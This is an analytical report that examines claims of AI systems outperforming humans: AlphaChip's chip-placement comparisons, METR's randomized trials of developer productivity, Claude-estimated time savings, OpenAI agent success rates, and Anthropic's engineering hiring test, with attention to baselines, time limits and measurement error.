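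Readers also can't check the comparison, because Mirhoseini and colleagues don't say how many designers there were or how experienced they were, and they kept the five test blocks confidential. They add that the designers may have evaluated their layouts with a slightly different version of the software. A report on tests of an AI model's dangerous chemistry capabilities would not meet the STREAM standard's minimum requirements if it gave this little detail about the people in its human baseline.

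The published scores compare AlphaChip with humans on seven measures for each of five blocks. AlphaChip did better in 20 of the 35 comparisons, the humans did better in 14, and one was a tie. Added up over the five blocks, AlphaChip's layouts used about 3% less wire and 4% less power. The humans' layouts mostly had less horizontal congestion, but this matters little because both sides were well within the limit. "Superior or comparable" is a fair description of these results, but "superhuman" would be generous.

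### An older method as a rival

The *Nature* article also compared AlphaChip with *simulated annealing*, an optimisation method from the 1980s. Annealing starts from some layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by an amount Δ, annealing still keeps it with probability

$$p = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where *T*, the "temperature", falls steadily during the run. At a temperature of 0.005, a change that raises the cost by 0.01 has a 14% chance of surviving. At 0.001 the chance is about one in 22,000. Keeping some bad changes early on lets the search escape from layouts that no single change can improve.

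In Google's test, annealing produced layouts with 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's, although it had three times as much time. It also had more computing, with 2,880 CPU-hours per block against AlphaChip's 1,920, counting one GPU as ten CPUs. But AlphaChip's figure omits pre-training, which matters here because annealing needs none. Pre-training took 19,200 CPU-hours by the same conversion. Divided among the five test blocks, it raises AlphaChip's total to 5,760 CPU-hours per block, twice that of annealing.

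A second group at Google thought the annealing baseline was weak. In an internal manuscript, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* (2022), they added two kinds of move, chose better starting layouts and gave both methods equal computing resources. They tested the methods on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. According to Markov, the improved annealing typically beat AlphaChip in less time, and pre-training helped little at best. On one IBM circuit, AlphaChip's layout needed 60% more wire than the layout from RePlAce, an academic placement program (44.1 units against 27.5).

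Google declined to publish the manuscript. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, report that an independent committee inside the company found that the experiments didn't support the conclusions. They also say that simple scripts got much better results from AlphaChip than the manuscript reported, good enough to beat the stronger annealing. They point out that Markov didn't disclose in his review of the manuscript that he had co-written it, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. These are good reasons for somebody else to test AlphaChip.

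The 2023 San Diego study was the first such test. Its senior author, Andrew Kahng, had welcomed the method in a 2021 commentary for *Nature*, as The Stack's *AI outperforms humans in chip design breakthrough* reported at the time. He later retracted the commentary. He was also senior author of RePlAce, which Google said its method had beaten.

Cheng and colleagues rebuilt two parts that Google had released only as programs without source code, and wrote their own annealing program, which ran 320 searches in parallel. They trained AlphaChip from scratch. Annealing, human designers and a commercial placer from Cadence all outperformed it. Drawing on this work, Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that Google's code took 32.31 hours, annealing 12.5 hours and the Cadence program three minutes. It also reports that, over 18 chip designs from the same work, Google's layouts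 averaged 35% more wire than RePlAce's, and annealing's averaged 17% more.

By the 2023 figures, AlphaChip failed Markov's test for such comparisons, which requires a method to produce better results in the same time or equally good results in less time. But it is open to question whether the San Diego group actually ran AlphaChip.

### Google's reply and the second test

Goldie and colleagues object to leaving out pre-training, which they compare to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go program, by a version that has never seen a game. Their other main objections concern computing, training time and the choice of chips. The updated assessment addresses each of them.

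| Objection to the 2023 study | Change in the updated assessment |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | uses the network that Google pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and released in 2024 |
| 26 processes collecting experience, and Google had 512; 8 GPUs, and Google had 16 | 256 processes; still 8 GPUs |
| Training stopped too early | twice as many training rounds, and repeated attempts when a run fails |
| Old 45 and 12 nanometre designs | adds 7 nanometre designs, including the only test design that Google has made public |

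Cheng and colleagues also improved the annealing. Its 80 parallel searches now pause nine times during a run, and each time the eight best layouts replace all the others before the searches continue. The next table shows results for three processor designs after full routing with commercial software. Ariane has 133 macros, BlackParrot has 220 and MemPool Group has 324. Lower is better in every column.

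| Design | Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Timing violations (total, ns) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 7 nm | AlphaChip | 0.950 | 1.01 | 105 | 36 |
| | Annealing | 0.928 | 0.89 | 141 | 11 |
| | Human | 1.461 | 1.18 | 82 | under 12 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | AlphaChip | 0.908 | 8.88 | 1,449 | 58 |
| | Annealing | 0.808 | 7.27 | 425 | 10 |
| | Human | 1.186 | 6.52 | 357 | under 12 |
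| MemPool Group, 45 nm | AlphaChip | 1.108 | 112.5 | 32 | 91 |
| | Annealing | 1.175 | 115.2 | 6 | 12 |
| | Human | 1.715 | 107.6 | 12 | under 12 |

On the two larger designs, the human layouts use less wire than AlphaChip's (27% less on BlackParrot) and have better timing. On Ariane, the human layout uses more wire but has fewer timing violations. Annealing clearly beats AlphaChip on BlackParrot, but on MemPool Group it has a higher proxy cost and uses slightly more wire. Across all nine combinations of design and technology, Cheng and colleagues found that annealing had the lower proxy cost in six and the shorter wiring in seven. Each method had better timing in about half the cases.

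Timing figures from single runs deserve little trust. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7 nm Ariane, the timing violations ranged from 60 to 355, with an average of 160. Ten annealing runs ranged from 37 to 141, with an average of 94, and the table happens to show the worst of them. The timing scores in *Nature* also call for caution because they come from only five blocks.

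For BlackParrot in 45 nm technology, AlphaChip used 21,507 CPU-hours, 24 times as many as the 896 used by simulated annealing. The Cadence program used under three CPU-hours, finished in 20 minutes and produced a layout with 30% less wire than AlphaChip's. Even if AlphaChip's CPU-hours were overstated by a factor of two or three, it would still have used at least eight times as many as annealing.

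The hours in the table don't contradict Google's six, but the two can't be compared directly. Cheng and colleagues expected their computers to train about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's recommended set-up, and they doubled the number of training rounds, which together make training about five times longer. Dividing Ariane's 36 hours by that factor gives about seven, close to Google's figure, though the larger designs would still take roughly 11 and 18 hours. The annealing times also depend partly on the researchers' choices, because they set the length of each run to stay under 12 hours.

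Google published its own score for its public version of Ariane, so that design can be used to check whether Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip properly this time. They got a proxy cost of 0.761 with the released network, better than Google's 0.787 (lower is better). Annealing reached 0.750. Its lead over AlphaChip is about the size of the normal variation between runs, so it is safer to call the two methods tied on proxy cost for this design, though annealing took a fifth of the time.

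Google has also said that AlphaChip works in production on blocks with over 500 macros. To test larger blocks, Cheng and colleagues joined four copies of Google's Ariane into one design with 532 macros. The pre-trained network succeeded where training from scratch failed, which supports Google's point that pre-training matters. But the pre-trained network took 189 hours, while annealing reached a slightly lower cost in ten hours.

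Cheng and colleagues list no remaining gap for any of the objections. This seems right for pre-training and training time. They also have a good answer on computing, because a 2022 paper by Google researchers recommended eight GPUs and said that more collecting processes only make training faster. The objection about the choice of chips is still open. Their 7 nm designs are small public processors, mostly in an academic version of the technology, while Google pre-trains on older TPU blocks and then places new ones. A network could be very good at placing TPU blocks but ordinary on other chips. Google's claim about its own chips would then be true, but the method would be much less useful to anyone else.

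The test also covers the method as *Nature* described it. Google now recommends a newer program for placing the cell clusters, but Cheng and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because they wanted to test the original claim.

### A low cost and a good chip

The human layouts have by far the highest proxy cost on all three designs. Yet on the two larger designs, the human layouts beat AlphaChip's when measured on the finished chip. This raises doubts about proxy cost, the score that both AlphaChip and annealing optimize.

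Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, all with low proxy costs, and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their ranking by each final measure. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of layouts and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The third column converts the correlation into the share of pairs on which the rankings agree.

| Final measure | Correlation with proxy cost | Pairs in the same order |
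|---|---|---|
| Wire length | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total timing violations | 0.09 | 55% |
| Worst timing violation | 0.05 | 53% |

Choosing the layout with the lower proxy cost is hardly better than choosing at random when the goal is better timing. This isn't surprising, because the proxy cost formula has no timing term.

Goldie and colleagues had replied to a similar result in the 2023 study. They noted that the correlations were positive, that the study covered one old design, and that it left out all layouts above a certain proxy cost. The last point is fair. Including bad layouts would probably have raised the correlation, since a very high proxy cost surely does predict a bad chip. They also compared optimizing the proxy to training language models to predict the next word, which makes the models useful for much else.

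But a claim to beat experts depends on comparing layouts at the top of the range, which are all decent, and the proxy score doesn't show which of those is better. More hours of training or annealing therefore lower the score without reliably improving the chip. Human designers instead use the commercial software's evaluation, which is slow but measures what they care about.

### Production chips and the missing data

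Google's best evidence is that it accepted AlphaChip's layouts and built chips with them. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation, as well as seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. The chip company MediaTek has adapted the method for its own products. Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts on unimportant blocks to support its research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, given what the chips are worth, and say it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust.

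I find no reason to doubt that the layouts were good enough to use.

The counts don't show whether AlphaChip's layouts were better than the designers' own, because Google hasn't said how many blocks it tried the method on or how many layouts the team rejected.

In May 2020, Google ran the right kind of test for a "superhuman" claim, a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked unlabelled layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip produced the best layout most often and human experts came second, but they don't give the score against the human experts, which the "superhuman" claim depends on.

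To settle the matter, Google would have to release that score, the final measurements of both layouts for each block, and the hours that the designers and the computers spent. Outsiders can't produce any of this. *Nature* investigated the article in 2023 and 2024, then published an addendum from its authors but did not retract it. Markov has also alleged research misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published study in which outsiders had reproduced the original claims.

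In 2026 the trading firm Hudson River Trading and a start-up called Partcl held an open contest in macro placement on the public IBM circuits. All entrants had the same limit on running time, and their macros could not overlap. In *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading) and Partcl Macro Placement Challenge*, naveenvenkat reports a winning average score of 0.9507. The shared time limit and public designs remove two of the main complaints about the *Nature* comparison. However, the contest scored entries by proxy cost, and by that measure the human layouts in the San Diego table would have come last on all three designs.

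## Estimated and measured time savings in software work

Neither OpenAI nor Google has published measured working times for the people in its comparison. Such gaps are common in claims about speed because a computer's running time is easy to log, while someone usually has to guess how long a person would have taken. Researchers have tested such guesses in an experiment with software developers. The developers thought AI had saved them time, but the times they recorded for each task suggested that it had slowed them down.

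### A trial with a control group

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the experiment described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), using AI tools from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code.

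Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. These were leading tools at the time but are far weaker than today's, so we can't tell from the trial how current AI affects developers' work.

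The developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so using AI to split one job into several or write longer code could not inflate the result. Earlier studies that counted lines of code or submitted changes were vulnerable to such inflation. The code also went through each project's normal review, and the measured time included corrections requested by reviewers. The trial therefore compared the time to an accepted result in both groups, except for a few changes that never passed review.

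Becker and colleagues estimated the relative change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time without AI}]} - 1$$

A value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time. They had also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Source | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
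| Forecast of 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast of 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

The measured slowdown of 19% has a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

The developers also reported the measured times themselves, by writing down how long they had spent on each task, and most of them recorded their screens. Judging how much AI helped was harder than remembering how long a finished task took, because nobody did any task twice and the developers had to imagine doing the same task without AI. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (forecast and recorded times had correlations of about 0.6), but they got the direction of AI's effect wrong.

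Because the interval starts at 2%, the true slowdown may have been tiny. A 20% saving is far outside the interval, so there is stronger evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down.

### Why the tools didn't help

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using recordings, interviews and comparisons between subgroups. They found evidence for five:

- the developers expected too much of AI, and so probably used it where it didn't help;
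- they knew their own code very well;
- the projects were large and complicated;
- the AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted less than 44% of it;
- the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project works.

The evidence on ten other explanations was mixed or missing. One is that developers may have traded speed for ease, since some found that working with AI took less effort. The evidence was against the remaining six, including cheating, unfamiliar editing software and outdated models. Becker and colleagues call the whole analysis speculative because 246 tasks are too few to divide into many subgroups.

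The screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, in addition to the time they spent writing instructions. GDPval's calculation similarly counted checking and rework, which used up most of the time the model saved.

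Most of the five explanations describe people with unusually little to gain from an assistant. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large time savings on new projects or in unfamiliar code. METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude from the slowdown that AI tools were useless in general. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant warned that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake, because newer models needed much less guidance.

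### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published these estimates the following February:

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
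| Ten of them, second trial | from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI may well have gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up within a year, as the table suggests, but both new intervals include zero. METR also considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

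One developer told METR that they avoided submitting tasks to its trial that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours either way. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task, the remaining nine take 18 hours either way, and the trial shows no saving.

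This type of selection makes AI look less useful than it is, and unfinished tasks can do the same. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers mainly abandon long tasks, the average time without AI will be too short. METR thinks its new estimates are probably lower bounds on the benefit. It also thinks AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley noticed posts that nonetheless presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

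The first trial also had some selection. The participant who warned about citing it had held back large open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Randomization makes the two groups comparable, but it only covers the tasks that people submit.

Agents also make time harder to record, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand and 90 minutes with an agent, but the developer spends only 15 of those minutes giving instructions and checking. The agent takes 50% longer in wall-clock time but saves 75% of the developer's labour. Some of METR's participants said they found it hard to report their time in such cases. If a developer recorded the full 90 minutes, the data would not show the labour saved.

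METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each person to work entirely with or without AI. The last option would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but developers who don't want to work for weeks without AI would be even less likely to sign up.

### Times estimated by Claude

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) avoided the recruitment problem by using work that people had already done. Claude estimated how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service would take with and without AI. By these estimates, the tasks would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cuts the time for a task by about 80%. The study did not measure how long the tasks took people, either with or without AI.

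To check the method, Tamkin and McCrory compared Claude's estimates with the time developers had recorded for software tasks. Claude's estimates tended to be higher for tasks that had taken longer, though they followed the recorded times less closely than the developers' own estimates did. This is useful evidence that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, but weaker evidence about the size of the time saving, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. The comparison also covers only software, while people use Claude for many kinds of work.

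The METR trial gives an idea of how large an error to allow for. Its developers believed that AI had cut their time to 80% of normal when the true figure was 119%, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. The next table applies an error of that size to a task with Anthropic's average figures. It also adds half an hour of checking after the conversation ends, which a transcript wouldn't show.

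| Assumption | Minutes without AI | Minutes with Claude | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimates | 90 | 18 | 80% |
| Unaided time is 1.5 times too high | 60 | 18 | 70% |
| 30 more minutes of checking | 90 | 48 | 47% |
| Both | 60 | 48 | 20% |

Developers in METR's study thought they had worked faster when they had actually slowed down. A misjudgement of the same proportional size would reduce an estimated saving of 80% only to 70%. Unrecorded checking matters more, because the recorded time is just 18 minutes and even a small addition would change the saving a lot.

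Both of these errors would exaggerate the saving, as would counting failed conversations as finished tasks. The Decoder reported that Anthropic cut its forecast of AI's effect on productivity roughly in half when it later looked at how often Claude succeeds. Claude estimated the human time in that analysis too. The estimates could also understate the saving if they assume a skilled professional but the actual user is a beginner, who would have needed much longer alone.

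The sample also includes only tasks that people chose to bring to Claude. They presumably avoid asking it for things it does badly, so the 80% can't be applied to all the work in a job. Selection had the opposite effect in METR's second trial, where developers withheld the tasks that AI helps with most.

### Human hours as a way to sort tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), released in November, estimates how often agents completed tasks delegated by the company's research staff without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

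The hours here describe the task's difficulty, much as they do in METR's time horizons (covered in a later section), so the 46% does not imply a speed ratio.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains how the company made an earlier version of this measurement. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. The report doesn't say whether OpenAI compared those estimates with recorded working times. If the estimates are too high, easy tasks end up in the two-to-four-hour group and raise its success rate; estimates that are too low have the opposite effect. A constant error in either direction would make the 46% misleading but couldn't easily explain why the success rate doubled between March and October.

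The Rundown AI notes that a change in what researchers delegate could explain part of the rise in agents' success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for the code that runs finished models. If those were the only two types of work and monitoring grew from a tenth of the tasks to half, overall success would rise from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers would still benefit from having learned what to delegate.

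The September figures also leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Subtle failures are probably harder to detect than successes, so the reported rate is probably too high.

Success rates also depend on what counts as success. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so the rate of unaided success would have been less than half as high. Automatic tests can also pass work that a project would not accept. METR (2025) gave an early-2025 agent tasks from software projects like those in its first trial, and the agent's code passed the tests on 38% of them. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's results by hand and found none that a project could accept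 without changes. Current agents are much better, but a success rate still needs a check of this kind before it can be treated as a rate of accepted results.

If the 46% is right, the break-even rule from the GDPval section implies that delegating a three-hour task saves labour time when giving instructions and checking the result take less than 83 minutes (46% of three hours). This assumes that the agent works in the background and the researcher discards failed attempts. At March's 23%, the limit was 41 minutes. Many three-hour research tasks probably needed between 41 and 83 minutes of instruction and checking, so delegating them would have wasted time in March and saved time in October.

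### From faster tasks to more output

Even an accurately measured saving on one task doesn't translate directly into the same gain for a person's work as a whole. If a share *p* of someone's working time goes on tasks that AI makes *k* times faster, and the mix of work stays the same, total output grows by a factor of

$$G = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

An 80% saving means *k* is 5. For a developer who spends 30% of the week on such tasks, G is about 1.32, a gain of 32%. If AI did those tasks instantly, the gain would still be only 43%, because the other 70% of the week's work would take as long as before. OpenAI's September report makes the same point about research, where the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's effort. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, give a similar warning about science in general.

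In practice, the mix of work changes when people use AI. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a small reporting tool in one hour instead of ten. If she would have built it anyway, she has saved nine hours. If it wasn't worth ten hours to her, she wouldn't have built it by hand, so AI has saved her no time. She has instead spent an hour to gain a tool that she values at less than ten hours of work. An estimate based on the transcript would be nine hours saved in both cases. Some developers in METR's second trial said that they took on different kinds of tasks when they had agents.

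METR (2026) therefore asks about speed and the value of the work separately in a May survey on AI use, but warns that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The trial supports that warning, since its developers were wrong by a factor of 1.5 about work they had just done.

The number of hours agents run doesn't measure output either. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. If an agent's hour were worth a researcher's hour, each researcher would be producing the work of almost seven people. The closest thing to an outside measurement of output is METR's November 2026 estimate for another company, Anthropic, whose models were improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as they had historically (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but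 it had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. The benchmark tasks were also clearly defined, so research with vaguer goals may have sped up less.

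## A two-hour limit: Anthropic's hiring test for engineers

Anthropic has scores from real job applicants on an engineering test it uses in hiring. Its AI models have taken the same test, and a program scores people and models in the same way, so the comparison doesn't need human graders or estimates of working time. In November 2025 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had beaten every human candidate within the test's two-hour limit. The published scores support this, but they also show that the best person was still well ahead when there was no time limit.

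### Speeding up code on an imaginary chip

The test is for performance engineers, who make code run faster on AI chips. Applicants get a slow program and a simulator of a fictional chip. They rewrite the program to produce the same results in fewer *clock cycles*, the basic time steps of a processor.

The program sends 256 numbers down a branching tree for 16 rounds. At each branching point it looks up a value in memory, combines it with the number, and uses the result to choose the left or right branch. In one cycle, the chip can do many operations, including arithmetic on eight numbers at once, but it can load only two values from memory.

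*Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, an independent write-up of the task, explains why the limit of two look-ups per cycle matters. Sixteen rounds with 256 numbers make 4,096 look-ups, which take at least 2,048 cycles at that rate. But the top of the tree holds very few values (one at the first level, two at the second, four at the third), so the program can load those once and then select among them without going back to memory. If the look-ups come in groups of eight, there are 512 groups, and this method is worthwhile for more than 280 of them. The rest need fewer than 928 cycles of loading, which makes a total below 1,000 cycles possible.

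So it is easy to get stuck at a little over 2,000 cycles, but anyone who finds a way past that point can reach a much lower count.

### The announcement and the designer's account

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 "scored higher than any human candidate ever" within two hours. According to a footnote in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, this result used "parallel test-time compute", meaning the model made several attempts and a selection step chose among them. The footnote also reports that the model matched the best-ever human candidate when it worked without a time limit in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

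Tristan Hume, the engineer who designed the test, gave a fuller account two months later in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026). He writes that over 1,000 candidates have taken it since early 2024. They originally had four hours. In May 2025 he tried Claude Opus 4, which beat almost all the humans within that limit, so he wrote a harder second version. He also cut the limit to two hours, because finding a free four-hour slot was delaying applications by weeks.

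He published these scores for the second version, which starts applicants at 18,532 cycles:

| Cycles | Model | Time | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | many hours | Anthropic's test-time compute harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2 hours | ordinary Claude Code session |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | many more than 2 hours | harness |
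| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours | improved harness |

The best human solution within two hours took about 1,790 cycles, which the ordinary session only matched. The claim that the model beat the best person therefore depends on the run with the harness, which produced a solution that took about 12% fewer cycles.

Opus 4.5 had some help even in the draw. It had stopped after concluding that memory speed ruled out further progress, and most people stop there too. Hume then told it what cycle count was achievable, and it found the trick. Being told that a better answer exists is a valuable hint when the main obstacle is the belief that there isn't one. Hume doesn't mention a similar hint for the harness runs.

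The table omits the best human score, achieved with unlimited time, because Anthropic keeps it secret. In the notes released with the public test, Anthropic (2026) lists the score as "??? cycles" and describes it as substantially better than 1,363.

That is hard to reconcile with the footnote, in which the model without a time limit matched the "best-ever human candidate". Most likely, the footnote refers to the best candidate within two hours, since the ordinary session reached that score. VentureBeat repeated both parts of the footnote, including the multiple attempts, and its readers could easily have concluded, contrary to what Hume reported, that people had no advantage left even with unlimited time.

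"Any human candidate ever" also covers fewer people than it seems to. Most of the 1,000 candidates probably took the four-hour version, because the two-hour version was in use for only a few months before Opus 4.5 was released. Anthropic hasn't published how many took each version.

### Where the curves cross

According to Hume, people typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. That leaves about an hour for improving the code. If reading took as long under the old four-hour limit, people then had about three hours for improving it. Opus 4.5 passed Anthropic's hiring threshold in under an hour.

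The effect of a time limit is easiest to see by plotting score against time. Take a test scored from 0 to 100, with invented numbers. A person reads for an hour and then closes in on 100. An AI system starts improving immediately but levels off at a ceiling, *A*. With *t* in hours, and the person's score at zero for the first hour, the two curves could be

$$\text{person}(t) = 100\left(1 - e^{-(t-1)/4}\right) \qquad \text{AI}(t) = A\left(1 - e^{-t}\right)$$

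| Time limit | Person | AI with a ceiling of 70 | AI with a ceiling of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 22 | 61 | 78 |
| 4 hours | 53 | 69 | 88 |
| 8 hours | 83 | 70 | 90 |
| 12 hours | 94 | 70 | 90 |

The person overtakes the weaker system after 5.8 hours and the stronger one after 10.2. Each AI wins at shorter time limits and loses at longer ones, so the choice of limit determines the winner, even though neither side's ability at the task changes. People take longer to overtake better models, and once an AI's ceiling is above 100, they don't win at any time limit.

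Several real runs on Anthropic's test flatten in this way. Opus 4.5 took almost six times as long to reach 1,487 cycles as to reach 1,579, an improvement of 6%. In dmytro's test, described in *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 2,160 cycles in half an hour and then barely improved over two more hours. Its score and Opus 4's 2,164 are both just above the 2,048-cycle barrier, so probably neither model found the way around it.

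However, a model's curve depends on its harness. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the test in two harnesses. In OpenEvolve, which follows fixed rules about which earlier programs to build on, the model reached 2,740 cycles after 363 evaluations. In the researchers' own harness, which leaves such decisions to the model, a single agent reached 1,350 cycles after 56 evaluations. The same person might easily beat Opus 4.6 in the first harness and lose to it in the second.

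Extra time can also help the AI. While looking for a replacement test, Hume tried a problem about rearranging data in a chip's memory. Opus 4.5 failed to find the most efficient solution at first, but succeeded when he let it think for longer. He eventually chose puzzles with a tiny and very unusual set of instructions, where people could still outperform Opus 4.5 because the problems were unfamiliar, rather than because they had extra hours, as on the old test.

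### RE-Bench and longer time limits

METR had measured the same pattern in 2024 with RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), a set of seven machine-learning research tasks such as speeding up code for graphics processors. Professional researchers provided the human baseline. METR designed the tasks so that people would make some progress early but still have room to improve after eight hours, because scores can't show the effect of extra time once everyone has reached the maximum.

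The host of The Cognitive Revolution summarises the results in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview with METR's Neev Parikh. People achieved little in the first two hours but kept improving. The AI agents made progress almost at once but later tended to get stuck in loops. Over eight hours, leading models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, ranked between the 10th and 40th percentile of the human experts. Keeping the best of several runs helped the agents a lot, but not enough to match the top experts.

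Parikh explains that METR gave the human experts and the AI agents the same amount of time mainly because it was simple. If METR had given them equal budgets instead, the researchers would have wanted to vary spending on labour and computing separately, which is difficult with many human participants. An hour of an expert's time cost much more than an hour of the agents' text generation, so equal budgets would have given the agents more attempts.

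Those models are far behind today's, and a long time limit no longer reliably favours people. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* reported that Opus 5.5, given up to 12 hours to improve a working program, had beaten the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. Each finished expert solution gives a single score, not a record of how the score improved over time, so the result can't show whether the same experts would have caught up with another week. It does show that an AI system can make good use of a long time limit.

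### Many attempts within one limit

Running attempts in parallel is a way of spending more without breaking a time limit. Suppose a single two-hour attempt has a 5% chance of beating the best human score. With *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

which is 81% for 32 attempts. The wall-clock time is still two hours, while the machine time has grown to 64. Anthropic hasn't published how many attempts its harness made or what they cost, so the announcement supports a claim about elapsed time and none about effort.

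The result is still meaningful, though. The human score was also the best of many attempts, because Anthropic compared the model with its top candidate rather than a typical one. Choosing the best attempt also takes almost no effort on this test, since the simulator counts the cycles, whereas in the translation example at the start of the report, somebody would have had to read 200 manuals.

The fairest description is that a model with several tries beat the best of an unknown number of people with one try each. That matters to an employer who wants fast code by this evening, but the ordinary session is more useful for comparing a single run of the model with a single engineer.

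Eight hours of total time can also be divided, for example into four attempts of two hours each. An agent that gets stuck after about an hour will often do better with fresh starts, and it loses little by restarting. People lose much more when they start afresh. If four engineers each work for two hours and spend the first hour reading, half of their combined time goes on reading, compared with an eighth for one engineer who works all eight hours. Comparing the best of several short AI runs with one long human attempt can therefore be reasonable, provided that the total hours are the same and the report gives the number of runs.

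Qu and colleagues let four copies of Opus 4.6 work in parallel and share notes and earlier solutions. The group reached 1,103 cycles, 18% fewer than a single agent. It also made 596 evaluations, compared with the single agent's 56, so some of the gain may come from more searching. Both set-ups ran until they stopped improving, with no two-hour limit.

### Candidates who had help from Claude

Anthropic let candidates use AI on this test, as they would on the job. The person with the best two-hour score used Claude 4 heavily and steered it, so the headline comparison was between a new model and a person using an older one.

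If Claude 4 helped the candidates, this makes the human baseline harder to beat and so strengthens the claim. But the result doesn't show how well the best candidates do alone, or what a strong engineer could do with Opus 4.5. Such an engineer could at least match the model's score by giving it the whole test.

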